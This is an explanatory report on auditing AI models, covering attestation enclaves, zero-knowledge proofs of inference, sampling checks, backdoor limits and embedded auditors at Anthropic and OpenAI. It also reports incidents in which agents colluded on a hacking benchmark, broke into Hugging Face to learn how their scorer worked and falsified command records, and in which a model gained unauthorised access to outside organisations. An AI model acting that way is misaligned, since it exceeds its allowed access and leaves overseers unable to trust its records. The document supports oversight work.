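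A developer can publish a hash of its weights to commit to which model it claims to be using, but it could still run a different one. The auditor therefore needs evidence that the committed weights produced the results. Even a trivial update to the weights changes the hash, and someone then has to judge whether the old audit still applies.

### From an audit result to a customer's reply

*Attestable Audits* uses enclaves to connect the hash, the audit and the product in three steps:

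1. If the model is too large for the enclave that will run the audit, the developer compresses it inside another enclave. That enclave signs a statement linking the hash of the original model to the hash of the compressed one.
2. The developer loads the model into a new enclave, and the auditor loads the test code and questions. The enclave runs the tests, then signs a statement linking the hashes of all three to the result. The statement goes into a public log.
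3. Customers use the model through an enclave that compares its hash with the log and stops if they differ. Each reply comes with a signed statement linking the model, the prompt, the reply and the audit result.

The design aims to let outsiders verify which model the auditor tested, which tests the auditor ran and which model produced a given reply. It also aims to keep the weights and test questions secret, make the enclave's software and all the hashes public, and prevent data from carrying over between users' sessions. A customer who received a dangerous reply could use the signed statement to show a regulator that the reply came from a model with a good audit score.

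The prototype ran Llama 3.1 8B, compressed to four bits per weight, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. It used Amazon's Nitro enclaves, which had no GPU, and produced 1.84 tokens per second at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. The same number of processor cores without an enclave cost $2.61, and an ordinary GPU cost $0.12 and produced 202 tokens per second. The enclave was therefore about 48 times as expensive as the GPU. The paper's summary gives a ratio of 21.7, which is the ratio for the processor without the enclave. Most of the extra cost came from not having a GPU, and the 2026 tests of enclaves with GPUs found much smaller slowdowns.

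Compression is a weak point because the enclave can prove that one model came from another, but not that the two behave alike. The compressed model answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the full-precision version on the GPU, although the full-precision version could also read longer texts. A developer should therefore sell the version that the auditor tested.

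An auditor could extend this design to internals by putting a probe in the test code. The signed statement would then cover the recording of the activations as well as the score. The enclave should log each run when it starts, to prevent the developer from hiding bad runs.

All of this relies on the chip's signature, which attackers have forged on some enclaves. *Attestable Audits* suggests running an audit on several manufacturers' chips so that readers can choose which to trust. That makes the result harder to fake, but a flaw in any one chip could expose the weights and the tests.

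### How a zero-knowledge proof works

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation is correct without revealing its secret inputs, and it does not rely on a chip manufacturer. Suppose a developer has two hidden weights, 3 and 5. The public input is (2, 1), and the developer claims that the output is 11, which is 3 × 2 + 5 × 1.

1. The developer picks two random numbers, say 7 and 4, as a mask. It commits to the weights and the mask, and publishes the mask's own output, 7 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 18.
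2. The checker picks a random number, say 10.
3. The developer multiplies each weight by 10, adds the mask and reveals the results, 37 and 54.
4. The checker calculates 37 × 2 + 54 × 1 = 128 and compares it with 10 × 11 + 18, which is also 128.

The checker cannot work out the weights from 37 and 54 without knowing the mask. If the developer had falsely claimed an output of 12, the last sum would have been 138 instead of 128. The developer could have made the sums agree by publishing 8 instead of 18, but only by guessing in advance that the checker would pick 10.

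For this example to work, the developer has to use a kind of commitment that lets the checker confirm, without opening it, that 37 and 54 came from the committed weights and mask. Real systems also calculate with remainders after division by a very large prime, so that the mask hides the weights completely and a lucky guess is practically impossible. Instead of waiting for a checker to send the random number, the developer can generate it by hashing its own earlier messages, then publish a single proof that anyone can check.

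Models also contain steps that are not simple sums, such as choosing the larger of two numbers. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) expresses this step as an equation. If c is the larger of a and b, then (c − a) × (c − b) = 0, and neither bracket is negative. For 4 and 7, the answer 7 passes, 4 fails because 4 − 7 is negative, and 9 fails because 5 × 2 is not zero. A proof about a whole model has to cover a huge number of such conditions, so it takes much longer than running the model.

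### From image classifiers to large language models

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues used these methods in ZKAUDIT, an early system for auditing hidden models. The developer commits to its training data and final weights, and proves that training on the data produced the weights. An auditor can then request any calculation on the data or weights, such as a check for a copyrighted work in the data, and the developer returns the answer with a proof.

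ZKAUDIT has been tested on MobileNet v2, a compact image classifier, and on a small film recommender. An audit could cost as little as $108 for the classifier and $10 for the recommender. Proving the training calculation for a single image took between 47.5 and 328 seconds, depending on numerical precision, but checking the proof took about 10 milliseconds. ZKAUDIT hides the weights but reveals the architecture, which many developers of closed language models also keep secret.

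Proofs for language models took longer to become practical. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) reports that the system in *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proves a run of GPT-2 in about 22 seconds. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an earlier system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds for the larger Llama-2-7B.

Two much faster systems appeared in November 2026. Anthropic and its academic and industry partners released FlashProve, which they tested on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters. The only earlier proof for that model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*). FlashProve takes about nine seconds for the same number when it batches requests. Solberg's Sable works on smaller models.

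| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion parameters) | Qwen2.5-32B (32 billion) |
| Speed on one GPU | About 110 tokens per second | About 44 tokens per second |
| Time compared with running the model | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of proof | 19 megabytes for 1,024 tokens | 141 megabytes for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads | 19 seconds on one core |
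| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The two rows on speed are only roughly comparable, because the teams used different GPUs and measured normal running time on different software.

FlashProve is already fast enough for some audits. At 110 tokens per second, proofs for 10,000 requests of 1,024 tokens each would take about 26 hours on one H100. The developer also has to prepare a commitment, which takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. Proving every reply to customers would be far too expensive for most services.

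Auditors should check what each proof covers. According to Solberg, FlashProve by default proves only which token the model ranks as most likely to follow a given text. An optional mode checks every token of a stored reply, but less strictly. FlashProve does not check random sampling, and it accepts a reply that someone has cut short. Sable covers the whole reply, including the random choices and the decision to stop. However, each Sable proof leaks a little information about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would expose a closed model.

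Both systems also prove the calculations of a slightly different model from the one a developer would normally run. Ordinary models use rounded decimals, and the same calculation can give slightly different results on different runs. FlashProve and Sable replace the decimals with whole numbers so that each calculation has one right answer. On ordinary text, FlashProve's version had a different most likely token from the original at 7% to 9% of positions, and Sable's at about 14%. A proof about the whole-number version is therefore good evidence about the product only if the product uses that version.

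The software could contain mistakes as well. Anthropic's team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify FlashProve's main security guarantees. But Pogorelec reports that the team does not promise that its paper, the Lean version and the code people run all match.

An auditor can use these proofs to check the model's internals as well as its answers. A proof of a run already covers the activations at every layer, so adding a linear probe would require proving only a few thousand more multiplications and a final comparison.

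### Checking a random sample

Checking a few random replies afterwards takes much less work than checking them all. If a fraction f of the replies came from the wrong model, a check of k random replies will miss the problem with probability (1 − f)^k. A check of 50 replies would miss it 0.5% of the time if 10% came from the wrong model, but 61% of the time if 1% did. The developer must commit to a record of all its replies before it learns which ones the auditor will check.

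The auditor can check a reply by running the committed model again on the same text, but the replies may not match exactly even if the developer is honest. GPUs do not always add numbers in the same order, and the order can change the rounding. For example, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 can give 0.6 or 0.6000000000000001, depending on which two are added first. The *AViD Workshop 2026* summary mentions that in models that send each token to a few experts, a small difference can also change which experts the model uses.

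Models usually pick tokens at random, so the auditor also needs the seed, the number that starts the random number generator. In the earlier example, "Paris" had a probability of 93.6% and "Lyon" 4.7%. A random number below 0.936 would select "Paris", and one between 0.936 and 0.983 would select "Lyon". If rounding errors moved the first boundary to 0.935, the choice would change for only one random number in a thousand. A different model would usually move the boundaries much further. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues propose a similar check to catch thieves who hide stolen weights in a model's replies. The hidden data would consist of tokens the model was very unlikely to pick with that seed.

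Song points out that such checks work only for someone who has the weights, the full text and the seed, which customers of a closed model do not have. An auditor could rerun the sample inside an enclave, or on a separate machine on the developer's premises after checking the hash of the weights loaded there.

Sampling can also reduce the computation that proofs require. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a method in which the developer commits to the intermediate numbers from a run and then reveals only those along a path through the network. For Llama-2-7B, committing took 5.8 milliseconds and checking took 12.4 milliseconds. But the developer also has to reveal the weights on that path, so every check would count towards the limit on what may leave the secure environment.

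Song's own design keeps the sampled parts secret and allows for normal rounding errors, so the developer can keep running its usual software. But with the default 315 samples, the developer could skip just under half of the computation and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth of the computation would take 2,073 samples. A proof with a weaker guarantee took 450 seconds of GPU time for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, so the design is far from handling a leading model.

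### Comparing two interfaces

An auditor without the weights or the seed can still test whether two interfaces serve the same model by sending both the same prompts many times and comparing the replies. Suppose that, when asked for a random number from 1 to 10, the audited model answers "7" 40% of the time and a substitute does so 30% of the time. With about 350 replies from each interface, the auditor would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at a false alarm rate of 5%.

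If the developer sends only a tenth of its customers' requests to the substitute, "7" will come up in 39% of the public replies, and the auditor will need about 37,000 replies from each interface. A real test would gain some power by using many prompts, but the number of replies needed would still rise steeply as the substitution got rarer. Song likewise says that nobody can detect occasional substitution from the visible text alone.

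Differences may also have an innocent cause, such as a new system prompt. An auditor who receives full logits can test the model's identity more directly, because the set of logits a model can produce acts as the signature Finlayson and colleagues describe.

### Certifying part of a model's structure

The checks so far can identify a model but cannot show whether its weights contain anything dangerous. In *ServeGuard*, Dahlem and Vieira (2026) try to rule out one kind of hidden behaviour in adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that companies sell to modify open models. A buyer might use a monitor that reads certain combinations of the model's activations and flags suspicious ones, but a malicious adapter could respond to activations that the monitor does not read.

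In GPT-2, the monitor that Dahlem and Vieira study misses 640 of the 768 activation dimensions. Flagging adapters that use the unmonitored dimensions does not work, because legitimate adapters use them too. Dahlem and Vieira therefore ask the publisher to build an adapter that can read only what the monitor reads, and to prove that it can read nothing else.

Suppose a layer has three activations, h₁, h₂ and h₃, and the monitor reads only the first two. An adapter that calculates 2h₁ − h₂ would pass because the monitor reads both activations it uses, but one that calculates 2h₁ − h₂ + 4h₃ would fail because the monitor doesn't read h₃. In matrix form, the publisher proves that A = C·M, where M describes what the monitor reads, A describes what the adapter reads, and C is some matrix the publisher knows. The proof keeps A and C secret. It took between 6.4 and 48 seconds to produce and less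 than 0.35 seconds to check.

The certificate's usefulness depends on the monitor, because a backdoor that uses h₁ and h₂ would pass and the buyer would have to hope that the monitor recognised it. Dahlem and Vieira assume that the monitor is well chosen but do not prove it. Their method also requires the original model to be public, so that anyone can work out what the monitor reads. For a closed model, the developer would have to prove what the monitor reads as well. The certificate applies to the adapter as published, so the buyer still needs attestation or a similar check to know that a company is running it unchanged.

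### What a correct proof leaves open

A proof that a probe ran on the committed model shows that the score was computed correctly, but not that the probe can detect deception. The lie-detection probes that Goyal and colleagues tested worked far better on familiar lies than on new ones, and a proof of their scores would have been equally valid in both cases. Similarly, a model that behaves well because it recognises a test can pass an audit in which every hash matches.

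Even an auditor with a verified copy of the weights could miss a backdoor. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find. In one version, the model misbehaves only if the input contains a valid digital signature that only the trainer can produce. An auditor who could only send queries would never trigger it, though one with the weights might notice the signature check. They also showed that, for certain simple networks, even someone with the weights and the training data could not tell a backdoored model from a clean one.

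Today's language models may not contain such backdoors, and looking for cruder ones can still be useful, but a clean inspection cannot guarantee that a model has none. Auditors therefore also need evidence of how the developer trained it. Proofs of training are much less advanced than proofs of single replies. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports 131 seconds for the parts of the calculation it covers, for 512 tokens and a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, a trillion tokens of training would take about 8,000 years, so a developer could prove only a small sample. Even a complete proof would not reveal that someone had tampered with the training data beforehand, a limitation that Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge in ZKAUDIT.

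## What happens when auditors work inside the company?

Enclaves and cryptographic proofs are for parties that do not fully trust each other. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI took a simpler approach by inviting auditors to work in their offices, on company equipment and under contract. The arrangement resembles a research data centre, except that the host is also the subject of the research. The auditors can see records that outsiders never get, but few of the agreements so far expressly include access to activations.

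### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI brought in outside investigators in July 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face. The agents had been working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking exercises, and were supposed to be isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had been given exercises that were accidentally impossible to solve, so they looked for ways to cheat. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked.

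Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, agreed with OpenAI on seven questions to investigate. Most were about what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the benchmark had contributed to the misbehaviour. The investigators could not look into how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate. They also could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said was unavailable to its own researchers too.

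The investigators' main evidence was text, in the form of the agents' messages and transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning, so they had to check whether OpenAI had given them enough of it. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit, during which it supplied about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more. On a second visit, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the agents that wrote them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could match only three of those to an agent in the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

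The investigators described this gap in their draft report, and OpenAI invited them back for a third visit with about 1,300 transcripts. This time they traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that produced them, and another six to an agent. Other auditors could use the same test to look for missing records, but it is better at finding accidental gaps than deliberate ones, because a dishonest host could delete the same events from both sets of records.

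The third visit also changed the findings, because the investigators learned that some agents had falsified their command records, appearing to run one command while running another. They found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. All the cases they found were small tests, but they could not rule out better-hidden ones. So even when a company is honest and gives auditors nearly complete records, the model may have altered those records.

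Three people could not read so many long transcripts in six days, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the ExploitGym runs. Checking a sample of the results with another company's model would have been a useful safeguard, but OpenAI would have had to let that model process its confidential transcripts.

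### METR at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access and called on other developers to do the same. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Their access to internal tools roughly matches that of Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only within categories defined in advance, but it decides what falls into them.

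Anthropic also works with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture, and gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish. It embeds METR because some safety evidence would help malicious actors or reveal commercial secrets, such as details of computing power and training. Anthropic cannot publish this evidence, but an evaluator can examine it and report its conclusions to the public.

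It is unclear whether METR can examine activations. Anthropic's staff have used probes and steering to study evaluation awareness, so access like theirs could be extensive. But EconoTimes mentions only internal tools, and risk assessment staff may not use the same ones as interpretability researchers.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on September 12. Ten days later, the company published its priorities for outside assessors, summarised in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI wanted assessors to examine its safety cases, which are structured arguments that it is adequately managing the risks of an activity. They would check whether the evidence is sound, whether staff followed the safety case's conditions, and whether training rewards deception. OpenAI also wanted them to use grey-box access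 to test its safeguards.

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. It presented them as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord. The table combines OpenAI's descriptions, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), with details from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

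| Auditor | Staff and duration | Subject | What the auditor can see | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Whether models secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems | Not listed |
| METR | Not listed | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Replies from checkpoints, transcripts from training and tests, monitoring records | Not listed |
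| Transluce | Six weeks from early December | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, raw chains of thought, selected tests, transcripts, safety case documents | Not listed |
| Goodfire | Interpretability researchers, number and duration not listed | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | "Model internals" | Probably, though OpenAI's description does not specify which internals |

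A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training. METR could sample from checkpoints, which means running the saved model and collecting its replies. None of the terms in the table lets an auditor take away a copy of the weights.

Even without activations, METR can use checkpoints to compare versions of a model from different points in the run and see when a bad behaviour first appeared. This was outside the scope of the Hugging Face investigation. Within the selected run, METR can also set its own priorities and change its experiments as it learns more. OpenAI and METR have a preliminary agreement on a second project, which would test the systems that monitor OpenAI's models.

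The omission of activations matters most for Apollo, which plans to assess four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The last claim will be hard to test if OpenAI gives Apollo only written reasoning, because that can omit a model's suspicions or plans. Apollo had earlier argued that evaluators need activations, fine-tuning and steering for such problems. OpenAI has promised Apollo the tools needed for independent testing, which could include all three, but the published list does not mention them.

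Transluce may also run some of its own tools and tests on OpenAI's models. It can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. Every auditor should be free to publish this information, because otherwise readers cannot tell whether an auditor found no problems or was denied the access needed to look for them.

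### The one team that studies internals

Goodfire will use its own software to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns.

Mowshowitz welcomes the help but thinks the arrangement looks like contract work. He also cites a report by *The Information* that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined. The refusal might mean that Goodfire values its independence. Even so, work meant mainly to help a developer improve its model is closer to consulting than to an audit, because people outside OpenAI may not learn whether the model met any standard.

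The consulting could also make later audits harder. If OpenAI trained a model until one of Goodfire's deception probes stopped detecting deception, an outside auditor using the same probe could not tell whether the model had become honest or had learned to evade the probe. Goodfire could withhold some of its probes from the training team to preserve an independent test.

OpenAI could go further and let METR or Apollo run Goodfire's probes on the checkpoints they are already studying. The probes could stay on OpenAI's servers and return only scores. The auditors who report mainly to the public would then have some access to internals without building all the tools themselves in a few weeks.

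### Who may enter, and who may talk?

OpenAI must approve the Transluce employees who work on site, and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. It provides the devices, infrastructure and workspace, and pays for the computing. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also includes protocols for a secure on-site environment, conflict disclosures and "cool off periods".

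When auditors work on company equipment, the company can more easily keep weights and training data from leaving. But the auditors must trust the company not to look at their notes or secret test questions. An enclave could protect some of the questions, but not the auditors' conversations or their searches through company records.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo cannot publish information from conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

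Suppose an engineer mentions over lunch that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. The engineer might be mistaken, so asking for confirmation before publishing is reasonable. Apollo has some access to the monitoring records and could look for the gap there. But if those records were also missing and OpenAI refused to confirm the story, readers would learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

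Requiring approval before an employee can even talk to an auditor is harder to justify, because an employee worried about a safety problem may not want to tell management first. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. By her reading, only two of the four organizations can really talk to employees, and none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

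OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assessments, said the company was giving assessors deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. These points may be true, but they don't address the objection that a worried employee cannot approach an auditor in confidence.

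### What readers get to see

The companies have gradually become more open about what they withhold. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies shared their most capable internal models, the models' raw chains of thought and other private information. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then approved the non-public information that METR could include in the public version.

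In the Hugging Face investigation, METR could describe the general scope and terms of its work from the start, and OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. The private report quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts in the public report, so METR paraphrased some of the rest. METR says OpenAI redacted nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

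The redactions at Anthropic were more serious. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's AI research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

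METR had the right to disclose this, and published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some of the redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide. Much of the hidden evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. Redaction does the most damage in such cases, because other experts might have interpreted the same evidence differently.

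Anthropic's reason may still be sincere, because a precise account of how to speed up AI research could be valuable to a competitor and could make AI development more dangerous. But for this assessment Anthropic could redact "any non-public information", which is much broader than the predefined categories EconoTimes describes for the embedded team. Narrow categories would be more convincing if an independent reviewer decided what belonged in them.

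The OpenAI agreements have different limits:

- **Apollo** will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.
- **Transluce** has editorial control of its report, but cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI can also request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information.

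Both organizations can tell readers when restrictions affected their conclusions. Apollo Research calls this "meta-transparency" and considers it an essential part of the pilot. METR's experience supports that view, since OpenAI supplied much fuller data after the investigators wrote that the data they had was incomplete.

Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models, which is a large gap because it will study at least one. To reduce the harm, Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also take disputes about access or redactions to the committee. At least one group outside OpenAI's management will therefore see all the findings, though the public must trust the committee to act on them.

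### Why embed auditors at all?

Apollo Research argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model inside a company might also run copies of itself without permission or tamper with the training of its successor. An auditor judging these risks has to know whether the company's monitoring covers every use of the model and how staff respond to warnings, which even full access to activations would not reveal.

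*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance nonprofit GovAI, makes a similar case for embedding. It argues that embedded auditors can follow unexpected leads, and that developers can give them more access because they work under stronger security controls. GovAI recommends that developers start now with assessments of at least three subjects: how they monitor the AI agents they use internally, what those agents have permission to do, and whether their models are aligned. It also recommends that assessments be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every three months and a clear way to escalate concerns.

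By that standard, the OpenAI pilots are short, at six weeks for Transluce and four months for Apollo. A company could also change its monitoring the day after the auditors leave. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow their pilot in early 2027 with a fuller assessment that gives broader and deeper access, but they have not settled the details.

Embedding also limits who can do the work. Goyal and colleagues contrast a small group of embedded evaluators with significant access and a large body of outside auditors with less access but more independence. The two groups can partly check each other's work. Outsiders could test whether an embedded auditor's findings fit the released model's behaviour, and the embedded auditor could investigate odd results that outsiders find.

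Such checks need common methods. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's chief policy officer, said at a conference that inconsistent methods make evaluations hard to compare, and that repeating an evaluation may require the model's weights. Outsiders cannot repeat a test on a closed model's checkpoints, so the embedded auditor should publish enough of the method for others to try it on an open model.

### How independent are the auditors?

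Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI chose four credible partners but has not kept Altman's promise of employee-level access. Based on the published terms, this criticism is correct. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI did not claim otherwise in its statements to NPR.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because the auditor is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

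METR and Transluce do not accept payment from OpenAI for their assessments. METR did accept free use of OpenAI's models for the Hugging Face investigation, which METR estimated was worth about $400,000. This is much less worrying than a fee, because METR needed the models for the analysis and could not keep the benefit as income.

METR's need for future access is a greater concern. The investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident. METR acknowledges that this affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, although it stands by its substantive claims. OpenAI's feedback also led to changes in structure, emphasis and tone. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but any auditor who needs to be invited back is likely to face the same pressure.

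Under Anthropic's test of independence, evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. An evaluator can avoid financial dependence by refusing payment, as METR did with OpenAI. Operational dependence is much harder to avoid when the company supplies the office, computers, records and permission to enter.

The small number of auditors makes this worse. METR investigated the Hugging Face incident, is embedded at Anthropic and has an agreement with OpenAI. If METR fell out with one company, few organizations could replace it, and the company would have some influence over which one did. New auditors would bring new methods and have fewer social ties, but they would need time to learn how the company works. A company could start by admitting one new organization alongside an experienced one.

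### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares METR's team to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. The comparison holds in some ways, since both groups spend long enough inside an institution to learn how it works in practice, and both see information it cannot publish.

But US bank examiners have legal powers that METR lacks. They can examine all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, and obstructing an examination can be a crime. Their agencies can fine the bank, order it to stop unsafe practices and remove its executives. A bank cannot send its examiners away because it dislikes their findings. METR has only the rights Anthropic has agreed to, which is the point Gyges emphasizes most.

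Unlike bank examiners, whose reports are normally confidential, METR can publish its conclusions and disclose when redactions weaken them. Publicity can put pressure on a company that cares about its reputation, but it has less effect when the most informative evidence is missing, and it cannot force the company to fix anything.

Legal powers do not guarantee good oversight either. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had identified problems but had not done enough to make the bank fix them. AI auditors would need to be willing to use any powers they gained, which would be easier if their jobs and funding did not depend on the company they audit.

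Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by December 15, 2026, on how governments could support the funding, access and independence of embedded evaluators. A guarantee that the host company could not end their access would address the pressure METR described, because METR's staff would no longer have to consider the company's goodwill while editing a report.

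## What must developers open to auditors by law or by promise?

The auditors embedded at Anthropic and OpenAI see only what those companies have agreed to show them, but a law can require more. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a developer that refuses to open its model for evaluation, and its rules explicitly mention the weights. In the US, the main state laws require developers to publish information, and a voluntary agreement with the White House calls for them to hire their own auditors.

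| Instrument | Who can demand access | To what | Security conditions | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | The Commission, which can appoint experts | A general-purpose model, including its weights | Experts must keep secrets and follow security protocols | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU Code of Practice | Nobody, but signatories promise access to outside evaluators | Whatever is "appropriate" | The developer takes suitable precautions | None of its own |
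| EU Digital Services Act, Article 40 | A national regulator, on behalf of approved researchers | Data from very large platforms and search engines | Often a secure processing environment | 6% of worldwide turnover |
| California's SB 53 | No auditor | Published safety plans and reports | Developers can redact secrets | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | No auditor | Much the same | Much the same | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
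| White House Accord | Nobody, but companies promise to hire an auditor | Whether safety controls work | None set | None |

### The Commission's power to open a model

The European Commission's *Article 92* gives two grounds under the AI Act for evaluating general-purpose models, which include the language models behind chatbots. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can check whether a developer is obeying the Act when the information the Office has gathered is insufficient. It can also investigate risks that could affect the whole EU, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. In either case, it must first consult a board of representatives from the member states.

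The Commission can then request access through "APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API is an interface through which one program sends requests to another. Article 92 does not mention weights or activations, but the rules for applying it, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), list the weights, the computers that host the model, and "access to inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model". The last phrase seems broad enough to cover recording activations and steering. The Commission can ask for all the access that the developer's employees have. It can also set minimum speeds so that a slow interface does not stall the work.

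None of this requires the developer to hand over a copy of the weights. Each request must specify the technical means and suit the purpose of the evaluation, and the Act limits the Commission to data it strictly needs. A developer could therefore argue that experts should run their probes on its servers. But the Commission decides, and the developer may not impose limits that "materially impede an appropriate evaluation".

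The Commission can also make a developer switch off any logging that would record the testers' activity, but only as far as the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality require. Switching off the logs would help keep test questions secret, but they are one of the ways a developer might notice someone stealing the weights.

The Commission can choose outside experts from the scientific panel, from a standing list or through public procurement. It must consider whether an expert has had a contract with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. Agreements like the four that OpenAI signed do not automatically disqualify an expert, but the Commission may struggle to find people who can examine a leading model and have never worked with a company that makes one. Developers can object to an expert's appointment but cannot veto it.

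### Has the Commission used this power?

The European Commission's enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026, as Stan reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). A developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. The Commission can also ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, which might cost it more than the fine. But the AI Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" and keeps its formal powers for cases where these are not enough.

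By October, the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. The requests followed the attack on Hugging Face and a separate case in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. The AI Office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient.

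*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing the replies on December 6 and that formal investigations could open that month. These reports describe requests for information but none for access to a model, so the Commission does not appear to have used Article 92 yet. If the replies are also insufficient, it will have grounds to use it.

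The companies might challenge such a request. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One likely difficulty is that the agents escaped from test environments, and the Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. A broad reading of that exemption would leave many pre-release risks outside the Act.

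### What the Code of Practice adds

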